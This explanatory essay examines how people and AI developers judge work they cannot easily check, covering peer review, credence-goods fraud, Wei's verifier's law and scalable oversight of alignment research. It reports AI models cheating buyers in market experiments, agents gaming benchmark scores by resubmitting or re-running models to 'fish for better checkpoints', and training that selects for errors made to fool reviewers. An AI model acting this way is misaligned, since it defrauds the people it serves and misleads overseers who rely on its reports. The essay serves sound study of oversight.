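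The agents also had AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that could see only the finished paper. This copy didn't recommend acceptance in any round of revision, and it found many of the same faults as the human reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that this points to a generator–verifier gap in AI research, because the model could recognise bad work that it couldn't improve. They add that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. Another AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited it in their final reports.

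Even accurate criticism did little good. The AI reviews listed serious faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own methods, although both papers also broke the conference's page limit. The larger problem is that this kind of judging doesn't scale. Checking the work in detail was easy only for people who had already spent months on the same question, and Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers.

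### Making research easier to check

Researchers can make their claims easier to check, for example through preregistration, which means publishing their hypothesis and planned analysis before collecting data. If the psychologist had to name one memory test in advance, a reader would know that the significant result was not the best of 20. Some journals go further and accept a paper based on its plan, whatever the result. In 2021 Anne Scheel and colleagues found that 44% of psychology papers of this kind supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Researchers may choose this format for riskier ideas, but the difference is so large that this probably doesn't explain all of it.

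Checklists also help. CONSORT, a widely used one, sets out what a report of a randomised trial must include. Early-career researchers using a tool based on it detected missing information better than journals' usual process did, according to *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*. They needed less expertise because the checklist listed what to look for. But a completely reported trial can still be badly designed.

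When researchers share their data and code, anyone can rerun the analysis to check the published numbers, but that doesn't show whether the analysis was the right one. In 2018 Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not, though rerunning any team's code would have reproduced its answer. The results differed because the teams had made different but defensible choices, such as which other factors to adjust for.

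Models already do well on experiments that are easy to run and score. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, found that the best model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts on such tasks. Choosing what to study is harder to score. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist and found that the newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. As frmsaul (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, people still have to decide which measures are worth improving, and some questions are hard to turn into a measure, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

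## How do people judge work they could not do themselves?

Patients, passengers and car owners mostly judge work they couldn't do, unlike peer reviewers, who usually know how to do the kind of research they judge. Some of this work is easy to judge. A diner who can't cook can tell that the soup is too salty, but a patient with no dental training usually can't tell from an X-ray whether a tooth needs filling.

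### Recognising and recalling

People usually recognise far more than they can recall. In 1967 the psychologist Roger Shepard showed people about 600 words or pictures, then tested them on pairs of one old item and one new one. The median participant picked the old item in 90% of the word pairs and 98% of the picture pairs. Hardly anyone could have written down more than a few dozen of the words from memory.

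People can sometimes recall words that they fail to recognise, as Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson showed in 1973. This contradicted the theory that people recall something by bringing candidates to mind and then recognising the right one, which would make recall a form of repeated sampling with a verifier. Participants studied pairs such as "train" and "black". Later, when asked for words associated with "white", they often wrote "black", but they recognised only about a quarter of such words as ones they had studied. When the researchers gave them "train" as a cue, they recalled about 60%. The cue helped more than seeing the answer did, so the generator–verifier gap was negative for these words.

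Recognition also gets much harder when the wrong options resemble the right one. In 1979 Raymond Nickerson and Marilyn Adams showed Americans 15 drawings of a penny, a coin they handled every day, and fewer than half picked the accurate one.

### Judging without practising

Practice can improve judgment beyond what watching teaches. In *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players*, Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues showed videos of free throws to ten professional players, five coaches, five sports journalists and ten students, stopping each video early and asking whether the shot would go in. The players answered earlier and more accurately than everyone else. Their advantage appeared before the ball left the shooter's hands, so they were probably reading the shooter's body movements. According to Scientific American's *Basketball players beat sportswriters in this prediction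 game*, the players were nearly twice as good as the journalists.

The groups were small, and a talent for reading movement may have helped the players become professionals. Their advantage also lasts about a second, because once the ball reaches the hoop, the journalists can see whether the shot went in.

In some fields, people can learn to judge work by talking to practitioners instead of practising. The sociologist Harry Collins spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves, though he couldn't do their calculations or build their equipment. He and Robert Evans call the ability to talk and judge within a field without practising it "interactional expertise". *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) describes it as the medium of communication in peer review and on review committees.

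Collins tested himself in what he calls an imitation game. A physicist put seven technical questions to him and to a gravitational-wave physicist, and nine others read the answers. Seven couldn't tell who was who, and two took Collins for the physicist. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) reports a second version with eight questions, more people answering and several kinds of marker. Scores could range from 8 to 32.

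| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists familiar with Collins's work | Marked by two other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |
| Three physicists from other specialities | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Two social scientists familiar with Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |

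The specialists and Collins could easily tell the first two groups from the others. The social scientists with no knowledge of the field gave everyone about the same mark. General physics training didn't help much either. Collins later asked two physicists from another university, and one of them marked almost at random.

Collins's own marking shows how this kind of expertise goes out of date. He thought the physicists had all wrongly answered one question about why a future detector should be underground. His answer had been right ten years earlier, when he spent more time with them, but physicists had since changed their minds. He rejected right answers because he no longer had the conversations that had kept him up to date.

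The test involved very few people and covered only knowledge that people can express in a written answer. Still, even a larger gap in experience than Collins's may not matter for such knowledge. He told Scientific American's *Scientists Know Better Than You* that colour-blind people, who have spent their lives among people talking about colour, could answer questions about it so well that people with normal colour vision couldn't pick them out.

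People without the skill also tend to misjudge how good they are. In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning found that students whose test scores averaged in the 12th percentile thought they were in the 62nd. Critics have replied that some of this gap is a statistical effect, because anyone who scores badly through bad luck will seem overconfident. But Kruger and Dunning also had students mark other people's grammar tests. The weakest students marked less accurately than the strongest, and they didn't lower their opinion of themselves after seeing better work.

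Judging grammar takes the same skill as writing grammatically, since knowing whether a sentence is correct is most of what it takes to write a correct one. The same is true of physics answers. Judging takes less skill than doing when anyone can see or taste the result, as with a free throw or a salty soup. Between these extremes, a judge can sometimes learn enough to assess the work by talking to people who have the skill. Buyers often can't do that, and the person who knows most about the work is the seller.

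### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists classify goods by when the buyer can judge their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished between search goods, such as clothes, which buyers can inspect before paying, and experience goods, such as wine, which they can judge only by consuming them. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality the buyer can't judge even afterwards. Car repairs and medical treatment are the standard examples. A driver can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed a new gearbox or a ten-minute adjustment.

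Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer set out the usual model of such markets in 2006. A buyer's car has either a small problem or a big one, with equal probability, and only the garage can tell which. A small repair costs the garage 2 and fixes only small problems, while a big repair costs it 6 and fixes both. A working car is worth 10 to the buyer. Suppose the garage charges 6 for a small repair and 8 for a big one.

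| Problem | What the garage does | Buyer's gain | Garage's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small repair, charged as small | 4 | 4 |
| Small | Small repair, charged as big (overcharging) | 2 | 6 |
| Small | Big repair, charged as big (overtreatment) | 2 | 2 |
| Big | Big repair, charged as big | 2 | 2 |
| Big | Small repair, charged as small (undertreatment) | −6 | 4 |
| Big | Small repair, charged as big (both frauds) | −8 | 6 |

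Overcharging only moves money from the buyer to the garage, but the other two frauds also waste it. At these prices overtreatment doesn't pay, because the garage earns 4 on a small repair and 2 on a big one. If it charged 3 and 9 instead, it would earn 1 and 3, and would earn more by replacing the gearbox every time.

Two rules can limit the fraud. Liability prevents undertreatment because the seller must fix the problem. Verifiability prevents overcharging because the buyer can see which repair the seller did, though not whether the car needed it. Neither rule forbids overtreatment, but each can remove the seller's incentive for it. A seller who is liable but can lie on the bill earns more by doing the small repair and charging for the big one. A seller who can't lie on the bill has no reason to choose the wrong repair if both repairs earn the same profit, for instance at prices of 4 and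 8.

Without either rule, the theory predicts that nobody trades. Buyers expect the seller to do a small repair and charge the higher price. A small repair fixes the car half the time, so it is worth 5 to them on average. If they can get 1.6 by staying at home, the highest whole-number price they will pay is 3. The seller would then earn 1 and would also rather stay at home.

### What sellers do in the laboratory

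Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested this model on 936 students, who played buyers and sellers for real money over 16 rounds. These are the results when each buyer faced a single, anonymous seller:

| Rule | Buyers who traded | Big problems undertreated | Small repairs overcharged | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 53% | 88% | 18% |
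| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | – | 16% |
| Liability | 82% | – | 75% | 84% |
| Both | 82% | – | – | 81% |

Liability worked about as well as the theory predicts. Verifiability should have worked equally well but had no effect. Sellers rarely chose prices that gave them equal profits on both repairs, and most chose prices that made undertreatment more profitable. Even the few who chose equal profits often did the wrong repair. Dulleck and colleagues favour the explanation that some sellers resent the buyer's larger share. At prices of 4 and 8, an honest small repair gives the buyer 6 and the seller 2, while an unnecessary big one gives them 2 each, so a resentful seller can remove the difference without losing any profit.

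Even with no rules, 27% of sellers provided the right repair in every round. But buyers in the markets without liability earned less on average than they would have by staying out of the market.

Letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds cut overcharging from 88% to 62%. Buyers traded more often, but sellers undertreated them as much as before, and buyers' average profit fell slightly. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that reputation may have made buyers too trusting. Competition between four sellers lowered prices without making sellers more honest. In a related experiment, *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2013) found significantly more fraud when sellers competed on price than when prices were fixed.

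### Taxis, teeth and cars

Taxi rides make a clean real-world test because a satellite logger can record exactly what the driver did. In *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2011) sent three men on 174 rides across Athens, each asking for the same destination within a minute or two of the others. One spoke Greek and seemed local, one spoke Greek but said he didn't know the city, and one said the same in English.

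The average ride was 12.9 kilometres long, of which 1 kilometre was unnecessary. Detours were twice as long for passengers who admitted they didn't know the city. Drivers applied the wrong tariff to 19% of the English speakers and 7% of the Greek speakers. Drivers therefore cheated in ways each passenger seemed unable to check. A Greek from out of town probably knew the national tariff but not the route, so the driver took a longer route and charged the correct tariff.

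A passenger who can check may have no reason to if someone else is paying. In *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, a later experiment by Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter, drivers overcharged passengers more often when they mentioned that their employer would pay.

For *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2017), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent one patient to 180 randomly chosen Swiss dentists with the same X-ray. The patient had slight decay in the enamel, which should not be filled according to Swiss guidelines and four reference dentists. Fifty dentists (28%) recommended fillings anyway, at an average cost of 535 francs. Each proposed between one and six fillings, and together they named at least 13 different teeth.

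Such a wide spread of recommendations suggests that some of the dentists were honestly mistaken. But each extra day a patient waited for an appointment lowered the chance of an unnecessary recommendation by more than a percentage point. Dentists with open appointments don't read X-rays worse than busy ones, so money probably explains part of the result.

Henry Schneider visited car repair garages undercover and found all three kinds of fraud, although Balafoutas and colleagues point out that he couldn't rule out incompetence. Rasch and Waibel found that garages had more incentive to overcharge when they were in financial trouble or cared little about their reputation.

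Better-informed customers fare better. Dulleck and colleagues cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family.

### Paying for the part that can be measured

An employer can often check only some of an employee's work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that rewarding only the checkable part can be worse than offering no reward at all.

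In their model, a worker divides attention between several tasks and finds an extra hour equally tiring on any of them. If the employer pays a bonus for only one of two tasks, time spent on the other earns no bonus, so the worker moves hours to the first. On a fixed wage, the worker has no reason to favour either and will do a reasonable amount of both, as long as some work is agreeable in itself.

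Suppose a teacher spends 20 hours a week on arithmetic, which a test measures, and 20 on writing, which no test measures well. If pupils need both, we might score the result by multiplying the hours, which gives 20 × 20 = 400. If a bonus for arithmetic scores then leads the teacher to spend 45 hours on arithmetic and 5 on writing, the result falls to 225, even though the teacher works a quarter more and test scores rise. A fixed wage would be better. Similarly, models trained on rubrics that rewarded complete medical answers wrote longer but less accurate answers.

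Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for every other task that competes with it. They use this to explain why a magazine might pay a freelance writer by the word but give a staff reporter a salary. They also suggest grouping tasks into jobs by how easily an employer can measure them. One teacher could teach basic skills and earn a bonus, while another teaches writing on a fixed wage. This works only if the tasks can be separated, but a pupil's arithmetic may well depend on how well the pupil reads.

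The employer can also restrict what else a worker does. If nobody can measure how well an official does the job, banning private business during office hours at least removes one distraction. A salesperson on commission doesn't need this ban, because their pay already depends on what they sell.

### What people use instead of checking

Buyers who can't verify work themselves have several substitutes, each of which relies on somebody being able to check something.

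A second opinion relies on the two experts making independent mistakes. If each dentist wrongly recommends a filling 28% of the time, independently, both will do so only 8% of the time. Two Swiss dentists might also have named different teeth, which would warn even a patient who couldn't read the X-ray. Gottschalk and colleagues cite laboratory evidence suggesting that second opinions can reduce overtreatment. But the prospect of one may not be enough to do so. In some visits, their patient said he had also sent the X-ray to an internet platform for a diagnosis, and this made no significant difference to the dentists' recommendations.

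Warranties work like liability. A garage whose repairs fail 5% of the time can offer to redo them for free much more cheaply than one whose repairs fail 40% of the time, so the offer is some evidence of quality. But a warranty only helps if the buyer can show that the repair failed and the garage is still in business. As Dulleck and colleagues note, a court can't easily establish whether a patient is still in pain. Warranties also don't prevent overtreatment, and may encourage it, because a seller who is unsure of the diagnosis and must pay for failures has a good reason to do the bigger repair.

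Licensing leaves the checking to an examiner who has the skill. A licence can establish that a dentist was once competent, but it is little help in judging whether a particular filling is necessary. It may not even be a good guide to effort. Jishnu Das and colleagues sent people trained to pose as patients to health providers in India. They found that private providers without medical qualifications diagnosed and treated as well as providers in public clinics, because they put more effort into each patient. Both groups often gave unnecessary treatment.

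Reputation depends on earlier customers being able to judge the work. It works well in laboratory markets for experience goods, where buyers always discover that a seller has cheated them, and much less well for credence goods, where many never find out. Reputation sometimes works better in real markets than in the laboratory, because customers can pool their experience. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) cites a field experiment on repair services in which online ratings improved the service customers received, but giving customers the means to diagnose the fault themselves did not.

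Experts rely on reputation too. The physicist Joe Weber had lost his field's trust over earlier claims to have detected gravitational waves. In 1996 he published a paper claiming new evidence. Collins asked around and found that he himself was the only person who had read it. The paper looked respectable, and an outsider could not have known that physicists had already dismissed it.

### Language models as sellers

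Economists have begun to run the credence-goods experiment with language models as sellers, using the same costs and payoffs. Erlei recruited people online as buyers and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, act for the sellers with instructions to maximise their earnings. With no rules, it always did the small repair and charged for the big one. Only 15–20% of human sellers in the same study chose to overcharge, far fewer than among the students in 2011. The amount of fraud varies a lot with who is playing, but the rules had the same effect. Liability raised trade between people from 66% to 78%, and verifiability had no effect.

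Without rules, buyers were warier of model sellers than of human ones. Between 44% and 50% approached a model, depending on what data it had been given, compared with 66% for a human. The difference disappeared under liability.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) used GPT-5.1 for both buyers and sellers. In single rounds without rules, sellers with no stated objective always planned to cheat, and buyers stayed out of the market. Over 16 rounds, prices fell and nearly all buyers entered, but most sellers kept cheating. Buyers focused on how low the prices were and ignored the incentives those prices gave sellers. In one version, where sellers were told to maximise their own earnings and buyers could recognise them, each group of four buyers earned $55 over the whole game, compared with the $102 they would have earned by staying out. Telling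 sellers to care about fairness or total earnings removed nearly all the undertreatment.

That suggests buyers could check the seller's instructions instead of the work. In a further experiment, Erlei let human sellers hand their decisions to a model and choose its objective. When buyers could see the choice, sellers who had their models maximise the joint payoff got most of the trade, and these markets did better than those with only human sellers. The gain disappeared when the choice was hidden. Buyers could trust what they saw because the experimenters had set up the models. In a real market, somebody would have to check that a model had the objective its owner disclosed and acted on it.

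## Does ease of checking predict which tasks AI masters first?

AI developers, like people buying dental work or car repairs, can only reward what they can check. In 2025 Wei turned this into the verifier's law, a prediction that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check.

Wei names five conditions. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is (agreed truth), a check takes a few seconds (fast), and developers can run many checks at once (scalable). The verdict closely tracks the solution's quality (low noise) and can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them (graded).

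### From a check to a skill

An automatic check lets a model practise. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI whom the programmer Simon Willison quotes, says that to practise, a model must be able to start over, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic score for each one. A developer who runs 1,000 checks at a time gets about 17 million results a day if each check takes five seconds. If each takes ten minutes because a robot has to make a bed first, the developer gets 144,000 results a day and needs 1,000 robots.

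Disagreement between judges also limits what AI can learn through practice. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that no verifier with fixed verdicts can be perfectly accurate when people disagree about the answer. If six readers in ten prefer one essay to another, a reward based on a random reader's opinion favours the less popular essay 40% of the time.

A check can also guide a search without any training. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that does this. The user writes a program that scores solutions and supplies a crude solution to start from. AlphaEvolve shows a language model some of the programs it has tried, with their scores, and asks for an improvement. It runs the new program, records the score and uses the better programs in later requests. Bad suggestions do little harm because their low scores make them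 less likely to be reused.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. It also found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, which saved 0.7% of the company's computing resources, according to Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*.

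Novikov and colleagues left out problems that need manual experiments. Even for the others, someone must write the scoring program. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the hidden constraints and the scoring that led the system to valid solutions. Some tasks are therefore easy to check only because people wanted AI to do them and worked to make them checkable.

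### Six tasks and the five conditions

The table scores six tasks on each condition, with 0 for no, 1 for partly and 2 for yes. The scores are rough judgments, and another person's totals could easily differ by a point or two.

| Task | Agreed truth | Fast | Scalable | Low noise | Graded | Total | Where AI stood in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 | Gold-medal score at the International Olympiad (July) |
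| Software patches | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 | Half of tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours (by May) |
| Forecasting | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | Level with ten professionals (questions from May to August) |
| Household robotics | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 56% of trials in unfamiliar homes (September) |
| Essay writing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | No model met a research group's standard for its own work (November) |
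| Research taste | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 60% agreement with experts' preferences, against 77% for people (August) |

Software patches lose points because maintainers would reject about half of the fixes that pass the tests. Forecasting loses points because the answer may take months to arrive and a single outcome reveals little. If someone correctly gives each of ten events a 70% chance, about three of them still won't happen. For robots, *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reviewed about 150 verifiers and found a trade-off. A person watching the robot judges the result most directly but is slow and expensive, while a signal from the robot's own model costs almost nothing but shows little about whether, say, the bed is made.

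The software figure is from METR, as cited in Clark's *Automating AI Research* (2026), which notes that GPT-3.5 could manage only 30-second tasks in 2022. The forecasting figure is from Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Professionals led the best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, after leading by 20 points about a year earlier. The robot result is from Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026). The company Figure counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore. The essay figure is a loose substitute from *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), in which Hong gave six models real work tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None did them as well as the group expects of an employee.

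The ranking broadly fits the law, but it covers only six tasks, and anyone scoring them already knows how AI has done. The standard for success also differs between tasks. A model that writes worse than a professional researcher may still write better than most people, whereas almost any adult can fold a towel.

Essay writing also fits the law poorly if the question is what AI learned first. In 2023 GPT-4 could write a passable essay on nearly any subject but failed many math contest problems. It had learned to write mostly by imitating text, which requires no verifier. The law is about improvement through practice, so it applies better to AI progress since then.

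### Measurable failures and unmeasured taste

Alignment research allows a closer comparison, because some of its tasks have clear scores and others don't. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to retrain a small open model. Each attempt took about half an hour on one GPU, so the agents could try 150 or more methods for most failures.

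The agents earned a reward only for broad improvement, because their score combined three to five benchmarks by a geometric mean, which is zero if a method fails to improve on any one of them. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the distance to a perfect score. On another benchmark that the agents never saw, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures.

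For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. For three of the failures, no human idea both improved the score and kept the model's abilities intact. The comparison overstates the agents' advantage, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' result is the best of many noisy scores, while the researchers submitted at most seven ideas per failure. But being able to try hundreds of ideas with little effort is the advantage that Wei's conditions describe.

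There is no such score for judging research proposals, and language models were still poor at judging them that same month, as the TASTE results in the table show. The contrast supports the law, although choosing between proposals differs from retraining a model in other ways. For example, far more has been published about training methods than about why one proposal is better than another.

An agent can also score well without solving the problem. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, most of which involved resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which covers three projects at Arcadia Impact, reports that the metrics agents improve often don't match what the researchers wanted to know. Some failures have no benchmark yet, so agents have no score to improve.

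### When a clear score isn't enough

A test that Epoch AI published in October 2026 looks like a counterexample. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way to train a model after pretraining. They compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Everyone could agree on the score, yet Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

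Sol's figure would be 35% without an adjustment for how much its method slowed training. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models whose training data probably included the human paper did better but still fell short of its results, so having the idea was only part of the difficulty.

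A defender of the law could answer that the test met only some of the law's conditions. If a training run took 100 GPU-hours, each model's budget would cover 30 runs, compared with 6,000 of the half-hour runs that Chen's agents used. The score was also noisy enough that repeating a run could make a useless method look good. Both points are fair, but they make the law harder to test, because it rules out very little if every failure can be blamed on a missing condition or on the task not yet being solvable.

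Factoring a 600-digit number is a cleaner test, because it is hard even though checking an answer is instant and free of noise. It meets every condition except graded feedback, since a wrong guess doesn't show how close it was. AlphaEvolve, by contrast, works on problems where one valid solution can be slightly better than another. Wei treats the lack of graded feedback as a minor problem, because developers can average pass-or-fail results over many examples. That works for training on problems the model sometimes solves, but it doesn't help with a single problem on which every attempt fails.

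OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 open problems in mathematics and made progress on 372. Specialists or Lean could check a proof for any of these problems, so ease of checking can't explain why the model made progress on some and not others.

Forecasting raises the opposite difficulty, because AI matched professionals even though forecasts about the future are slow to check. Kim distinguishes between being able to check a problem itself and having a set of related problems with known answers. A model whose training text ends in January can forecast events from February to June, and a developer can score it immediately because those events have already happened. The bots' general knowledge may matter as much as this kind of practice, but the example suggests a better version of the law, in which early mastery of a task depends on whether similar tasks are easy to check and whether skill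 at those tasks carries over.

### Other explanations

AI may do best where it has the most examples to learn from. Salvador reports that Figure's robots completed 56% of their trials with a dataset of human behaviour and 9% without it. The chores were equally hard to check in both cases, so the improvement came from the data. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* that the company plans to spend a billion dollars in a year paying people to film themselves doing chores.

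*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) gives another example. Five Claude models nearly always behaved well in written scenarios, but often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Difficulty of checking is probably not the main reason for this gap, because a simulation is easy to reset and repeat. The gap may instead come from training data, since models have read far more text than they have seen of robots at work.

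Ease of checking is hard to separate from the amount of training data, because a model can generate answers and train on the ones that pass a check. Lu and colleagues found that across nine kinds of task, the ones models solved most accurately were also the ones they judged most accurately. This doesn't show that easy checking makes models better at solving, since knowing a subject well helps with both.

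**Commercial demand.** Karpathy argued in April 2026 that coding had progressed rapidly because tests provide a clear reward and because coding is worth so much to businesses that AI companies put most of their people on it. OpenAI's free voice mode still handled easy questions badly, and Willison notes that it ran on a much older and weaker model. Progress in mathematics is evidence that demand isn't the whole explanation, since few customers pay for Olympiad proofs. However, companies also value the publicity and use mathematics to improve reasoning in general.

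Demand or company priorities may explain differences between models better than ease of checking does. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares scores on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trails it in software engineering, 164 to 167. Both companies can check the same tests, so ease of checking can't account for the difference.

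Wei supports the law by noting that AI has solved most benchmarks, and that nearly all popular benchmarks meet the first four conditions. But a benchmark that is hard to score is unlikely to become popular. Suppose AI has mastered 30 of 50 checkable tasks and 30 of 50 uncheckable ones. If people build benchmarks only for the checkable tasks, they will see the 30 successes on those tasks and miss the other 30, even though ease of checking made no difference. Tests like Hong's, in which people judge ordinary work, reduce this bias, but they are slow and cover few tasks.

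### What would separate the explanations

Researchers could rate many tasks in advance on how easy they are to check, how much data exists and how much money they are worth, then see which rating best predicts progress. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* could be a starting point, since it lists over sixty tasks in AI research and rates how far AI automates each one. Researchers would need to rate ease of checking without seeing the automation ratings.

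Comparing tasks that differ in only one respect would give stronger evidence. If models improve as quickly at puzzles nobody will pay for as at office work that is equally easy to check, demand matters less than Karpathy thinks. If robots improve mainly when companies buy more video, and barely when the checks improve, data matters more than the law implies.

The most direct experiment would change only the verifier. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that writes verifiers for tasks that lack one. Its verifiers agreed with official verdicts more often than those from seven simpler set-ups on all four benchmarks that score a solution by running it. Its developers next plan to use such verifiers to train a model on its own attempts and test whether more accurate checks produce more improvement. If they don't, ease of checking is probably a proxy for something else, such as the amount of data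 available for a task.

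## Which oversight designs work for which size of gap?

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argued that people can supervise AI systems that outperform them, because evaluating work is easier than producing it. He applied this to recursive reward modelling. Suppose people can judge a summary of one chapter but don't have time to judge a summary of a whole book. They first train a model to summarise chapters, then use its chapter summaries to judge summaries of the book, and train the next model on those judgments.

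Leike's evidence comes mostly from ordinary life. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build, and employers assess their staff in far less time than the staff spend working. Leike also cites the NeurIPS experiment, in which a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and 12 to review, yet two committees agreed on 77% of papers, compared with about 65% expected by chance. Leike adds that the committees agreed 94% of the time about which papers to highlight, but each highlighted only about 3%, so random choices would have given about the same rate.

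The same post lists exceptions to the idea that judging is easier than doing. Writing your signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling whether some scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard. Food supplements are often of poor quality because buyers have no laboratory to test them.

Paul Christiano made a similar argument that year in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued that people couldn't verify an AI's contributions to alignment research. Christiano wrote that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". But he thought there is probably no reward that people would be happy to have an arbitrarily smart AI maximise as hard as possible. He was most optimistic about rewards from a verifier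 that gets smarter along with the generator.

### Errors chosen to pass

In *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike proposed using AI to do alignment research, which people would then judge. One critic objected in the post's comments that training a system to write proposals that reviewers like also trains it to write proposals that fool them.

Another commenter illustrated the problem with invented numbers. Suppose 2^200 possible documents look like good alignment proposals to a reviewer, and 2^100 of those are correct. A system that picks at random from the documents that look good has a 1 in 2^100 chance of picking a correct one. Giving the reviewer more time reduces the number of documents that look good, but perhaps not by nearly enough.

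A reply pointed out that this argument applies equally to people. Most of the persuasive documents a person could write are also wrong, yet people write good proposals. The counting argument assumes that documents are picked at random, but neither people nor models write that way. The outcome depends on whether training makes persuasive errors more common than correct answers, which depends on the verifier and on how strongly training optimizes.

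Leike offers a different defence, arguing that if nobody could judge alignment research, a person who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else either. That is a good point about research in general, but a commenter noted that the mistakes in people's proposals are honest ones, not selected to pass review. Rewarding a model for reviewers' approval can select for mistakes that reviewers don't notice, so a reviewer who catches most honest mistakes may still miss most of these. Training the model to imitate existing research instead would avoid much of this selection.

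In the same thread, Leike agreed that people will eventually find it very hard to tell good proposals from those that only look good. Leike doubted that people could reject every bad proposal unaided, and relied instead on the weaker claim that people with AI assistance can judge proposals better than similar AI systems can write them. Accepting a bad proposal matters much more than rejecting a good one, because a lab can make up for rejected good proposals by generating more.

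### Judging alignment research

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* divides research by how people judge it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats on its tests. Some resembles ordinary science, where people run experiments and argue about what the results mean. The rest is conceptual work, such as deciding whether an overall safety plan makes sense, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing. Carlsmith thinks people have a weak record of judging conceptual work, and points to persistent disagreements in philosophy and politics.

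AI's record so far fits this division. Agents at Anthropic beat experienced researchers on work that benchmarks could score, but the best model did little better than chance at choosing between research proposals.

Carlsmith suggests automating the experimental work first and using it to improve the methods for judging the conceptual work, for example by running many tests of AI-assisted review. The UK AI Security Institute's *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses a related plan, in which trusted agents gather experimental evidence that each new generation of agents is safe. Somebody still has to decide whether the evidence shows that the agents are safe, which is partly a conceptual judgment.

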